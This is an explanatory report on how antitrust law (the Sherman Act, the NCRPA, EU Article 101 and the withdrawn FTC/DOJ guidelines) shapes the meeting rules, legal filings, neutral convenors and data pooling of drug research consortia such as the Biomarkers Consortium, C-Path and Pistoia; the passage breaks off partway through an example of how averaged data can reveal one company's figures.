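# Antitrust guidelines and meeting rules in drug research consortia

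## Why rival drug companies need antitrust rules to do research together

A drug research consortium is a standing group of companies, often with public bodies and academics, that does research together under common rules. The member companies sell competing medicines, but they work together on things they all need and don't sell, such as methods for running clinical trials or laboratory tests that show whether a drug is harming a patient. The industry calls this research "precompetitive": rivals are willing to share the results because they compete on what they build with them. Since the companies are still rivals, antitrust law applies to their cooperation. This law (called competition law in most countries outside the United States) prohibits agreements and conduct that restrict competition. Consortia therefore have written rules on who comes to meetings, what they may discuss and what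 goes into the minutes.

For example, many experimental drugs harm the kidneys, and the usual blood test often shows nothing until much of the harm has happened. A company may notice that a protein in urine rises earlier, but it will have tested the protein on only a few of its own compounds, and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is unlikely to accept a new test on so little evidence. If ten companies pool their animal studies, they can compare levels of the protein with the damage seen in kidney tissue under the microscope for dozens of compounds, and submit the results to the regulator together. A group run by the Critical Path Institute did much the same with a set of urine tests, and in 2008 the FDA and its European counterpart accepted seven of them for use in animal studies. Each company then uses the tests on its own drugs and continues to compete with the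 others.

Where precompetitive research ends is partly a matter of opinion. At a 2011 workshop on cancer drugs, summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Legal Issues in Collaborations* (2012), the innovation consultant Bernard Munos put the boundary at the drug candidate, the compound that a company hopes to sell. He thought companies should share all the knowledge that comes before it. Munos was arguing about patents, but the distance between the research and a product matters in antitrust law too. As a practical reason for having a standing body, he said that negotiating separate confidentiality agreements for the Structural Genomics Consortium, which works out the shapes of medically important proteins, would have taken more effort than the research.

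### The main consortia

Each consortium has a convenor, usually a non-profit with no product in the market, that runs the consortium and its meetings. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a charity that supports the US government's medical research agency, has run the Biomarkers Consortium since 2006. That consortium brings companies and government scientists together to test biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or of a drug's effect. The Critical Path Institute, or C-Path, is a non-profit in Arizona that runs several consortia, most of them devoted to one disease or one kind of safety test.

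TransCelerate BioPharma, a non-profit founded in 2012, works on how clinical trials are conducted. Its 18 member companies invest, by its own figures, more than $130 billion a year in bringing new medicines to market. The International Consortium for Innovation and Quality in Pharmaceutical Development (IQ Consortium), founded in 2010, is an association of drug and biotechnology companies whose scientists meet in working groups on development and manufacturing. The Pistoia Alliance, first planned by people from four large drug companies, works on shared data standards and software. Its members include technology suppliers as well as drug companies.

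### Agreements between rivals

The main US statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, those words would cover a great many ordinary contracts, and the courts have long confined them to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also covers only joint conduct. A company that decides alone to abandon a line of research does not violate it, whereas two companies that abandon the same line by mutual understanding may well do so. The consequences can be severe: prison for individuals in the worst cases, and damages of three times the loss for private plaintiffs who win. (A later statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act or NCRPA, limits those damages for joint ventures that notify the government.)

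Under antitrust law, a court can infer an agreement from circumstances, even without a signature or an explicit promise. Similar behaviour is not enough on its own, as the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), because companies that face the same market often act alike without any contact. Other evidence must suggest that they did not decide independently, and a plaintiff's lawyer would look for a private meeting shortly before they all changed their behaviour. Consortium meetings therefore carry some risk even when nobody means to agree on anything, and a record of the discussion may later help or hurt the members.

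Once courts find an agreement, they have two main ways of judging it. The Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) gives the fullest official account of how these apply to cooperation between rivals. The two agencies have since withdrawn the document, but it remains a clear guide to the reasoning.

Under the per se rule, some agreements between rivals are illegal whatever their reasons or effects. The standard cases are fixing prices, limiting output, rigging bids and dividing up customers or territories. Companies cannot defend such agreements by arguing that the price was fair or that customers benefited. In one of the agencies' hypothetical examples, two of the only three makers of carburettors agree that one will supply car models of even-numbered years and the other those of odd-numbered years. They would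 save a significant amount on design and tooling, but the agreement is still illegal per se because they agree not to compete without combining any of their operations.

Everything else falls under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. The agencies first examine the agreement's nature and purpose and any harm it has already done. If doubts remain, they define the market, calculate the members' shares of it, and ask whether the members still compete outside the arrangement and whether newcomers could enter. They consider the benefits only if harm looks likely, and count only those the companies could not have achieved by practical, significantly less restrictive means. The rule of reason can also apply to a restriction that would otherwise be illegal per se, if the restriction is reasonably necessary to a real pooling of work or assets.

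The kidney consortium should pass easily, because its members combine data that none of them could replace alone and their work does not involve prices or sales. But calling a project a joint venture would not by itself protect it, nor would a worthy motive. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider a defence based on competition itself being harmful.

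### Why sharing information can be unlawful

Rivals can violate Section 1 without agreeing on any price. A seller who cuts a price hopes to win customers before rivals respond. If rivals will learn of the cut at once, the seller has less to gain and may not make it. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a customer. They had not promised to stick to any price, but the Supreme Court found a violation because the exchange had kept prices from falling as they otherwise would have. An exchange of information may be evidence of a hidden agreement on price, or it may itself be the unlawful agreement, in which case courts usually apply the rule of reason.

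Lawyers use the term "competitively sensitive information" for non-public facts about a company that would help a rival predict or match its decisions, such as prices, costs, pipeline plans and launch dates. Under the 2000 guidelines, prices, output, costs and strategic plans are generally riskier to share than other matters, current and future plans are riskier than historical information, and one company's figures are riskier than aggregated data that hide who supplied what. Five-year-old kidney readings from rats, merged across ten companies, would therefore carry very little risk, while the month in which a named company expects to start its next trial would carry far more. The agencies also gave credit for safeguards, such as keeping marketing staff out of a research collaboration or having an independent third party handle the sensitive data.

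### The dangers in joint research

Joint research can also weaken competition by showing rivals each other's pipelines, meaning the drugs they have in development. Companies announce some of these drugs but tend to keep quiet about early work, failures and exact timing, which pooled data can reveal. For example, the most useful compounds for validating a kidney test are ones that damaged kidneys, so a company's contribution could reveal which of its programmes is in trouble. A rival with a similar drug might then slow its own work, or cancel a trial it had planned only to stay ahead. Patients would wait longer or have fewer drugs to choose from, even though the companies had agreed only to share data.

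The more serious danger is that rivals agree to stop competing in research. In another of the agencies' hypothetical examples, three battery makers could each launch a battery that lasts a century. Each would like to be first, but all three would earn less if they all sold it. They agree on a technical standard that allows only copper parts, which rules out the new battery. The agencies would probably have treated that agreement as illegal per se. In a similar real case, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers in 1969, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled before trial.

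Some limits on separate research are defensible. Two software companies that build a product together might each promise not to do rival research, because each fears that the other would withhold its best ideas and use what it learned for its own projects. Under the 2000 guidelines, the agencies would have asked whether a less restrictive rule, such as a fixed contribution from each company, could prevent this equally well.

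The agencies considered most joint research to be good for competition. They also thought collusion over research was hard to sustain, because companies do their research in secret and cannot easily check whether a rival is keeping to an agreement. That reasoning is weaker when the rivals' scientists meet regularly and describe their work to each other. The agencies also listed circumstances that make harm more likely, and several of them fit the drug industry rather well: the members already earn high profits from a product that the new research might displace, only firms with special assets such as patents can do the research, and a slow approval process keeps latecomers from catching up.

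Some drug companies had been reluctant to work with others on experimental drugs for fear of antitrust law. Robert Leibenluft, an antitrust lawyer at Hogan Lovells, said in 2011 at the workshop that the Institute of Medicine summarised that the law should not stop them. He explained that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) hesitated to challenge research collaborations because so many never lead to a product, and that the further the work is from a product, the smaller the likely harm. He made an exception for collaborators who are the only ones working in a field. Leibenluft was probably right about early-stage science such as the kidney test, but he relied in part on a promise in the 2000 guidelines that no longer stands.

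### The European rule

The European Union's equivalent of Section 1 is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition, with an exception for arrangements whose benefits reach consumers. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement, and in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough to establish one. The rule also covers technical talks. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler, in meetings about exhaust-cleaning systems, had agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. However, the Commission publishes guidelines on cooperation between rivals, and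 a 2023 regulation exempts many joint research agreements below a set market share.

### US guidance since 2024

American companies have had no general guidelines on collaborating with competitors since 11 December 2024, when the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission withdrew the ones issued in 2000. The agencies said that the courts had decided many important cases since then, that the guidelines relied on other policy statements no longer in force, and that they did not address newer technologies such as artificial intelligence and pricing algorithms. They also said the guidelines risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes. The agencies left in place a related policy statement, under which properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns.

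The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). Melissa Holyoak, who dissented, wrote that the withdrawal left businesses "grasping in the dark". Bedoya (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, replied that the FTC would be failing in its duty if it left up flawed guidance on which companies might mistakenly rely. His argument has some merit, but the agencies conceded in the withdrawal statement that parts of the old text might still describe the law accurately. They did not identify those parts, though a company's lawyer would want to know which they were.

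The withdrawal did not change Section 1 or any court decision. Consortia mainly lost the research "safety zone" on which Leibenluft had relied. The agencies had promised that, barring extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge a collaboration over its effect on research competition if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. They had already removed a safe harbour for information exchanges in 2023, when they withdrew their policy statements on health care. An antitrust expert on the panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) recalled that lawyers in many industries had depended on that safe harbour for nearly three decades.

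The agencies began work on a replacement under the next administration. On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department announced a joint public inquiry with the FTC, by then chaired by Andrew Ferguson, the other dissenter of 2024. They asked which topics and technologies, such as data sharing, needed guidance, and what legal and economic developments the replacement should reflect. Comments were originally due on 24 April, but the law firm Williams Mullen gave the closing date as 21 May. On 21 May the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, requested a safe harbour for work on AI safety.

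No new guidelines appear to have come out by early December 2026. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance. Some suggested that the Justice Department could provide it through business review letters if it answered requests promptly. These letters state whether the department currently intends to challenge planned conduct.

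## What the consortia's written guidelines contain

Without official guidelines, companies depend more on the rules that each consortium writes for itself, very few of which are public. As of December 2026, none of the five consortia described above appears to have posted its antitrust rules for meetings on the open web, and the Biomarkers Consortium is the only one with clear public evidence of a separate antitrust policy. Some trade associations and at least one large drug company publish comparable rules, which are a fair guide to what such documents usually contain but don't prove what any particular consortium has adopted.

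### The Biomarkers Consortium

Work on the consortium's governing documents began before it had a name. The next steps listed in *IC Directors' Meeting Highlights* (2006), a summary of a February meeting at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), included choosing the name, assembling an executive committee and formalising business principles on intellectual property and data access. The partners announced the consortium that October and launched it in 2007.

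By 2010 the Biomarkers Consortium had five general policies, covering intellectual property and data sharing, antitrust, the award of grants and contracts, confidentiality, and conflicts of interest. David Wholley, then the consortium's director, listed them for an Institute of Medicine forum in *Precompetitive Collaboration in Biomedicine* (Wholley, 2010). By his account, representatives and lawyers of five organisations had negotiated the policies in advance: FNIH, NIH, the FDA and two trade associations, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) and the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO). All except BIO were founders of the consortium, according to FNIH, and BIO helped to organise it.

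The drug companies thus took part in the drafting through their trade associations. Menetski, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019) noted in *The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health Biomarkers Consortium* that PhRMA also had a seat on the executive committee years later. Wholley's list did not include the Justice Department or the FTC, the two agencies that enforce US antitrust law. NIH and the FDA do not enforce that law, so their lawyers' part in the drafting was no guarantee to members that the policy was sufficient.

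Each project added its own specific policies. By February 2010, the consortium had launched seven projects and approved eight more, and it had 52 contributing members, including 22 companies. Settling the general policies once, rather than for every project, probably saved a lot of negotiation.

The Biomarkers Consortium's antitrust policy used to be easy to find. Wholley's slides referred readers to the consortium's website for all five policies. The consortium also asked researchers to review its policies, including the one on antitrust, on its page for new proposals, so it evidently meant non-members to read them. No copy seems to be on the open web now, although web archives may have one. Without the text, we cannot tell which subjects the policy prohibits, whether a lawyer must attend meetings, or what happens to a member who ignores it.

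The Biomarkers Consortium's undated *General Intellectual Property and Data Sharing Principles*, a companion to its antitrust policy, is still available. The policy appears there only in the list of definitions, which describes it as a separate document. The principles bind everyone the consortium counts as a participant, including organisations that pay annual dues, companies that contribute to a project, and individuals from universities, patient groups and elsewhere who appear on its membership lists. Federal agencies take part on the same terms, except where federal law or policy requires otherwise.

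The principles give FNIH's lawyers two antitrust tasks. The lawyers review the binding agreement on who owns and may use a project's data and inventions before the project's members finally accept it. When a project uses existing data from several sources, its members must also consult FNIH's antitrust counsel about how far to merge the data. The principles have no rules on agendas, minutes or what people may say to each other at meetings.

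The consortium also screens projects before they start. In the process Wholley set out, a steering committee first judges whether an idea has scientific merit, is feasible and is precompetitive. A detailed plan then undergoes legal review and goes to the executive committee for approval. The legal review matters because "precompetitive" is the industry's own term. Contreras and Vertinsky (2016), in *Pre-Competition*, found no US antitrust statute, regulation, agency guidance, consent decree or court decision that recognised or defined it. The two law professors argued that companies and government agencies increasingly treat the word as a legal safe harbour. They thought this mistake could encourage early research that harms competition and discourage later-stage cooperation that would help it. A committee of scientists can sensibly use the word to choose projects, but a lawyer still has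 to apply the rule of reason to the chosen projects.

### The other consortia

According to the trade magazine BioPharm International (2020), the law firm Faegre Drinker Biddle & Reath runs the IQ Consortium's administration, provides legal support and oversees compliance with antitrust law. This lets the scientists concentrate on their projects. The consortium then had nearly 40 member companies, more than 1,700 participating scientists and over 90 working groups. The groups start on their own initiative and write their own charters and timetables. A "project champion" chairs each one, and the board reviews its activities once a year. With so many groups working at a distance from the board, written instructions for their chairs would be useful, but it is not public whether the law firm has produced any. The consortium's website has its membership rules and a list of more than 50 members,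 but no antitrust policy alongside them.

The Pistoia Alliance's public documents are mostly legal notices. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2009) records that Pistoia filed under the NCRPA on 28 May 2009, and a similar notice from the department (2026) covers membership changes that Pistoia reported in January 2026. Such notices identify a venture's members and purpose but do not cover how its meetings work. SelectScience, a trade website, credits Pistoia with a "robust legal framework" under which its 200 or more members pool their expertise. The text of that framework does not seem to be public.

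TransCelerate's rules are equally hard to find. TransCelerate's short index of its website lists a privacy policy but no antitrust policy, though the index may be incomplete.

C-Path calls itself a "neutral convener" that gives regulators and companies a precompetitive space to meet. Its membership and consortium agreements do not appear to be public, but some of its rules on data are. Conference slides from the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2017) cover the formal agreement under which organisations contribute data and the terms that users must sign electronically, once before they apply for access and again when they first log in. Among other things, users promise not to try to identify patients and not to use the data for purposes outside their application. These terms apply to database users, some of whom may never attend a consortium meeting, and do not cover what a chair should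 do when two companies start comparing their trial plans.

The Open Molecular Software Foundation (OMSF), a non-profit that supports open-source software for drug discovery, has published its antitrust policy without obvious difficulty. The policy covers OMSF's employees, consultants, directors and officers, as well as everyone in its working groups and on its advisory boards, including non-members. OMSF describes the policy as conservative and says it creates no duties beyond those in antitrust law. Lawyers have good reason to add that statement, because if a consortium's rules are stricter than the law, a plaintiff may point to a broken rule as a sign that the law was broken too. The same concern may lead other consortia to keep their rules private, but that is only a guess.

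### Published rules from the wider industry

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), Innovative Medicines Canada and the French drug company Sanofi have published full sets of rules that allow a comparison. ABPI and Innovative Medicines Canada are trade associations that represent drug companies in public policy debates. Their members usually meet to discuss matters such as proposed legislation rather than to do joint laboratory work. Sanofi's rules are instructions for its own staff.

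The three documents bind different parties. ABPI's *Competition law rules and procedures* apply to staff, visitors and guests at any meeting it organises, hosts or sponsors, including conversations on the way there or over coffee. Innovative Medicines Canada's *Competition Guidelines Regarding Meetings* make compliance a condition of membership for companies. The association's companion text, *Competition Guidelines*, also requires each member to run its own compliance programme, train the relevant employees and keep records such as agendas and minutes.

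Sanofi's *Collective initiatives among competitors* (2024) covers every employee who attends, or is likely to attend, a group that includes competitors. These groups include consortia, and the document applies to research staff as well as sales teams. A Sanofi scientist at a consortium meeting therefore has to follow both the company's instructions and any rules the consortium has.

Before the first meeting of a new group or project, a Sanofi employee fills in a questionnaire about the group's safeguards. The employee has to confirm the following:

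- Someone has checked the group's purpose under competition law.
- The group has a written explanation of the antitrust rules for its activity, and new members can get it.
- It has written rules for running meetings.
- Its membership rules are easy to find, objective and justified.
- A particular person is in charge of monitoring compliance.

If any answer is no, the employee must contact Sanofi's lawyers. The lawyers may press the group for better safeguards, or Sanofi may stop taking part. Sanofi accepts a few reminder points as sufficient.

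These instructions are also indirect evidence that the IQ Consortium, of which Sanofi is a member, has written antitrust and meeting rules. If Sanofi's scientists follow the instructions, they have either confirmed that the consortium has such rules or asked Sanofi's lawyers what to do without them. The rules therefore probably exist, and members can probably read them even though the public cannot, but the instructions don't show what the rules contain.

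The table compares the documents. "Counsel" means a rule that a lawyer must attend every meeting, and "sanction" means compliance is a condition of membership or participation. "Not public" means no text appears to be publicly available. For C-Path, TransCelerate, the IQ Consortium and Pistoia, public sources do not show that a separate antitrust document exists.

| Document | Agenda | Counsel | Prohibited topics | Minutes | Opening statement | Breach procedure | Sanction | Date |
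|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers Consortium: antitrust policy | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public (in place by February 2010) |
| Biomarkers Consortium: data-sharing principles | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Undated |
| C-Path: meeting rules | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
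| TransCelerate: meeting rules | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| IQ Consortium: meeting rules | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Pistoia Alliance: meeting rules | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
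| Innovative Medicines Canada (trade association): meeting guidelines | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | June 2015, reviewed January 2025 |
| ABPI (trade association): rules and procedures | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Reviewed July 2026 |
| Sanofi (company): instructions to staff | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | November 2024 |

The two trade associations and Sanofi agree on most of the procedure. All three expect an agenda and minutes, list subjects that people must avoid, and explain what to do if a discussion goes wrong. None requires a lawyer at every meeting, but all three tell people to consult one when in doubt. Innovative Medicines Canada and Sanofi also want someone to remind those present of the law at the start of the meeting, a step that ABPI's rules don't include.

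The texts cover enforcement in less detail. Innovative Medicines Canada makes compliance a condition of membership, but its guidelines have no procedure for suspending or expelling a company. ABPI warns that both it and the companies can be liable under competition law, but sets no penalty of its own. The sanction column fits Sanofi poorly because its employees are not members of an association; the company instead makes the instructions part of its code of conduct. The "yes" for the Biomarkers Consortium's principles refers to each project's rules on patents, data and inventions, which participants must follow to stay in the project.

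Following any of these documents does not guarantee compliance with the law. Innovative Medicines Canada presents its meeting guidelines as a reference only and advises members to consult their own lawyers. A company could also break a meeting rule, for instance by failing to circulate minutes, without restricting competition. The Biomarkers Consortium's project agreements, however, are binding contracts that one member could presumably enforce against another.

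A policy's date also matters. Sanofi warns its staff that investigators can seize chat messages and AI-generated minutes, and lawyers drafting a policy in 2006 are unlikely to have thought of AI-generated minutes. A US policy from before December 2024 may also rely on the official guidelines that the agencies have since withdrawn. ABPI reviews its rules regularly to keep them current, and has set the next review for July 2029. It is not public whether the Biomarkers Consortium has revised its antitrust policy since Wholley described it.

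### Rules for research or for trade associations

Some of the wording in this field comes from templates for trade associations. A handbook for associations on vLex, a legal database, ends with three samples: record-keeping guidelines, an antitrust compliance policy and meeting guidelines. All three are for associations, although the handbook also has a chapter on other kinds of collaboration between competitors. The meeting guidelines, titled *Association Antitrust Reminders and Meeting Guidelines*, have blanks for the association's name and list prices first among the subjects to avoid.

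At least two health organisations appear to have adapted such texts without much care. The Society for Clinical Research Sites (SCRS) represents places that run clinical trials. Its *Antitrust Compliance Policy* begins much like the sample guidelines, but has "trade Society's" where the sample has "legal issues involving trade associations", apparently because somebody replaced one word with another throughout the text. The Medical Affairs Professional Society (MAPS) serves company staff who discuss medicines with doctors and researchers. Its antitrust guidelines state that its purpose is to promote ideas and developments in "global online commerce", which looks like a remnant of another organisation's policy.

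Neither society is a research consortium, and a careless edit does not make the rest of a text unsuitable. This evidence also does not show where the Biomarkers Consortium's policy came from. Lawyers for PhRMA and BIO would have known trade association rules well, but they were negotiating with FNIH and two government agencies, and the group may have written the policy from scratch.

Starting from an association's rules makes some sense, because price-fixing and dividing up markets are illegal in any setting and bring the heaviest penalties, and a lawyer can adapt a familiar text cheaply. However, these rules suit people who meet to discuss policy. The Canadian and British lists both cover companies' confidential or future plans, but neither mentions laboratory results or clinical trials by name. At a meeting of the kidney consortium, the greater danger would be a remark about which company's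 drug had just failed, but a toxicologist who had read these lists beforehand might well conclude that the discussion was safe as long as nobody talked about prices.

Sanofi's instructions are more relevant to research. Its examples of competitively sensitive information include research programmes, plans for clinical trials and unpublished safety information. But a kidney consortium exists to pool safety data, much of it unpublished. Under Sanofi's definition, its members could still do so if, for example, the data were old enough or did not identify any company's product. Sanofi also tells its staff that research collaborations are subject to additional rules and must be reviewed by its antitrust department. For joint research, members therefore need to write down what they may share and in what form, as well as which topics are prohibited.

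The Biomarkers Consortium's data-sharing principles do this, and they are clearly written for research. Each project plan must state its objectives and limit existing data to what those objectives need. Other clauses protect competition outside the project. Members remain free to challenge one another's patents, and the owners of a new invention may not license it only to fellow members. A trade association would have little use for such clauses at a meeting about drug policy. Contreras and Vertinsky recommend similar practices for research consortia, covering the scope of the work, its governance, and what members should and should not share. They also want consortia to describe more carefully how a project benefits competition. On this point, the two trade associations ask only that a meeting have a legitimate purpose, whereas Sanofi tells its staff to make sure that the benefits of any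 cooperation project outweigh the risks to competition.

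## Setting up: legal filings, neutral managers and the handling of data

Before the scientists first meet, the founders of a consortium can lower its antitrust risk by taking several steps that US law does not require. They can notify the government of the venture, ask the Justice Department for its view, appoint a convenor with nothing to sell, and keep each company's raw data away from its rivals.

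### Notifying the government

The U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993), or NCRPA, began in 1984 as a law on joint research and now also covers joint production and the setting of technical standards. Its definition of a joint venture includes experiments and the collection, exchange and analysis of research information, which would easily cover the kidney consortium. A court must judge such a venture under the rule of reason and may not treat it as illegal per se. If the members defeat a frivolous or bad-faith claim, the court must make the plaintiff pay their legal costs.

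These provisions apply automatically, as the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* explains, but members who want to limit their damages must file a notification. If a court found that a venture's members had cost a group of hospitals $10 million, the members would normally owe three times that, or $30 million. If they had filed, they would owe $10 million plus interest. They would pay the hospitals' legal costs either way. The limit also applies to claims by state governments and claims under state antitrust laws.

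Any member can file for the whole venture by notifying both the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing the written agreement that forms it. A research venture has to name its members and describe its nature and objectives, and it supplies a draft notice for the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. The agencies have 30 days to publish the notice. Once it is published, the protection counts from the publication date or, if the agencies were late, from the end of the 30 days. The rest of the filing stays confidential. Whenever the membership changes, the venture must file again within 90 days to keep its protection.

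The Pistoia Alliance has been filing notifications for more than sixteen years. Its first, of 28 May 2009, named ten parties: Novartis, AstraZeneca, Glaxo, Pfizer and six technology suppliers. The Department of Justice published the notice 48 days later, so the protection should date from late June. In January 2026 Pistoia reported six new members and two departures, one of them the biotech company Galapagos. According to the Department of Justice, its previous filing was on 31 October 2025. A group whose membership changes therefore has to file regularly, though filing is not difficult.

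The wording of the first notification matters because the limit on damages covers only conduct within the notification's scope. Pistoia described its planned work on data standards, testing and branding in some detail, then added "such other activities as may from time to time be appropriate". A court might not accept that this phrase covers whatever the members later decide to do.

The U.S. Congress also left several activities out of the definition of a joint venture. Rivals may not use a joint venture to exchange information on costs, sales, prices or marketing unless the venture's purpose reasonably requires it, and they may not divide up a market. They may restrict each other's outside research only where this is reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of the venture's results or a member's confidential information. If two members of the kidney consortium informally agreed to delay competing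 drugs, they would lose both the guarantee that courts will apply the rule of reason and the limit on damages.

A filing is not official approval. The agencies do not have to assess the venture before they publish the notice, and members cannot use the agencies' response as evidence that their conduct was lawful. The government can still sue to stop the conduct, and European law applies as before.

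Pistoia is the only one of the five consortia whose filings are easy to find. It is unclear whether the Biomarkers Consortium, C-Path, TransCelerate or the IQ Consortium has filed, though they may have done so for individual projects or under other names. If they have not, courts would still judge their joint research under the rule of reason, but a successful plaintiff could claim triple damages. Most of these groups already publicise their members, so filing seems to have little downside apart from some paperwork.

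### Asking the Justice Department first

Founders can request a business review letter to find out what the government thinks of a plan. Joint ventures and information exchanges are two of the most common subjects, according to the Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?*. For these, the department tries to reply within 60 to 90 days if the companies submit the specified material at the start, though it calls this a target, not a deadline. For an information exchange, the material includes a sample of everything the companies plan to share, the safeguards that will hide each company's figures from the others, and any documents that discuss whether the exchange is legal.

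The best-known recent example in the drug industry took eight days and involved six companies that were working on antibody treatments for COVID-19 in the summer of 2020: Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GSK. Nobody knew which treatments would work, but demand for a successful one was likely to exceed what any single company could make. Few factories could produce antibodies on a large scale, and preparing one for a new product took months. The companies wanted to tell each other how much capacity they could spare, so that a factory would be ready for whichever treatment succeeded.

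Their request came from a lawyer for Eli Lilly on 15 July. Barnett (2020), in *COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter*, promised that the companies would observe these limits:

- They would share only technical details of factories and available capacity, details of manufacturing processes, and the sources and amounts of raw materials.
- They would not discuss the costs of inputs or production, or the prices of treatments.
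- They would not exchange information about whether to deal with particular customers, or on what terms.
- Each company would decide for itself whether to invest in more capacity.
- The exchange would end when the COVID-19 crisis no longer required it.

Anything further would fall outside the request. On 23 July, Delrahim (2020), the head of the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division, replied that the department did not intend to challenge the plan. He used a temporary pandemic procedure under which the department aimed to answer within seven days of receiving all the information it needed.

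Capacity was the most sensitive subject. Rivals who know each other's capacity may find it easier to cut output together and raise prices, and some of the six companies sold competing antibody drugs for conditions such as asthma and leukaemia. But each company would disclose only the capacity it had independently decided it could offer for COVID-19. Delrahim wrote that he would have been concerned if the companies had jointly moved capacity away from their other drugs to reduce supply. He also gave weight to the exchange's purpose of increasing output.

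A research consortium should be careful about relying on this letter. It covered manufacturing, and Delrahim counted the absence of joint research in the plan's favour because each company still had a reason to develop its own treatment. The letter applied for one year, followed what he described as a less thorough review than usual, and drew heavily on the 2000 guidelines, which have since been withdrawn. The companies' approach is still useful. They listed in advance exactly what they would share, and each decided alone how much it could offer. They promised nothing about agendas, minutes or having a lawyer in the room, so limits on the information itself were evidently enough for the department.

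The department issued more than 150 such letters between 1991 and 2021, including nine in 2020, but the programme then lapsed until officials announced its return on 8 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). Replies used to take three to six months, and the law firm expects that staff shortages could make them slower. It also warns that a letter does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. A consortium seeking protection from both the government and private claims might therefore want a filing as well as a letter.

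The department can also withdraw a letter. On 5 August 2026, less than a month after reviving the programme, it withdrew one it had issued in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote at company meetings. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026) reports that the department argued the firm had added consulting services that the letter did not cover. A consortium that starts new projects every year could go beyond what its letter covers much sooner. Requesting a letter is probably not worthwhile for ordinary pooling of laboratory data, but it may be for an unusual plan that involves capacity or future products.

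### Choosing a convenor

If one of the drug companies ran the kidney consortium, its staff would see every rival's failures. C-Path was set up to avoid this problem. In March 2006 it launched the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, which later won acceptance for the kidney tests. Members would share their laboratory methods and try out one another's tests, and C-Path would collect and summarise the results for the FDA, according to Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006). The FDA advised the consortium but was not a member.

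C-Path also restricted whose money it would accept. By the launch, it had received more than $11 million from the state of Arizona, local governments, foundations and other donors. Walker (2011), in *Critical Path Institute and the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, explained that C-Path refused money from organisations that develop FDA-regulated products, and from anyone else whose support would create a real or apparent conflict of interest. The rule was meant to make C-Path a neutral party that all the collaborators could trust.

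It is unclear whether C-Path still follows that rule. Slides by C-Path (2024) describe its partnerships as involving "shared risk and costs", which could mean that companies now pay part of the costs, or only that they contribute staff and data. C-Path continues to bring companies together, and in May 2026 it started a coalition of firms that develop alternatives to animal testing (*Critical Path Institute Launches New Approach Methodologies Developer Coalition*, 2026).

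A convenor that depends on two or three large members for money may find it hard to deny them a look at the data or to stop a discussion they want to have. But a convenor that refuses company money must find another funder, and few consortia can count on a state government. For antitrust purposes, the source of the money probably matters less than whether the convenor passes one company's secrets to another. The convenor's contract can forbid this whoever pays, and can require members to contribute equally so that none has special influence.

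Four drug companies founded the IQ Consortium because they had no common forum for technical and regulatory problems. According to BioPharm International, every member company has a representative on the board, so the rivals govern the group themselves. Because the consortium's outside law firm, Faegre Drinker, serves as its secretariat, the people who handle the paperwork can spot a legal problem before a lawyer would have to interrupt a meeting.

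A law firm that earns fees from a consortium is not fully independent of its members, and it is unlikely to employ the toxicologists and statisticians needed to analyse kidney readings. The lack of such staff may matter little to the IQ Consortium, whose working groups often produce papers, talks and webinars. A group whose main work is combining confidential data needs a convenor that can analyse the data, or an outside laboratory or university to do so under contract.

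### Pooling the data

In the simplest arrangement, members send their raw data to the convenor and get back only the combined results. How well this hides each company's figures depends on how many companies contribute and how much data each supplies.

Suppose the convenor of the kidney consortium reports the average number of drugs that members have abandoned because of kidney damage. If there are only two members, each can work out the other's number. For example, if company A has abandoned 4 drugs and learns that the average is 7, it can calculate that the total is 14 and that company B has abandoned 10.

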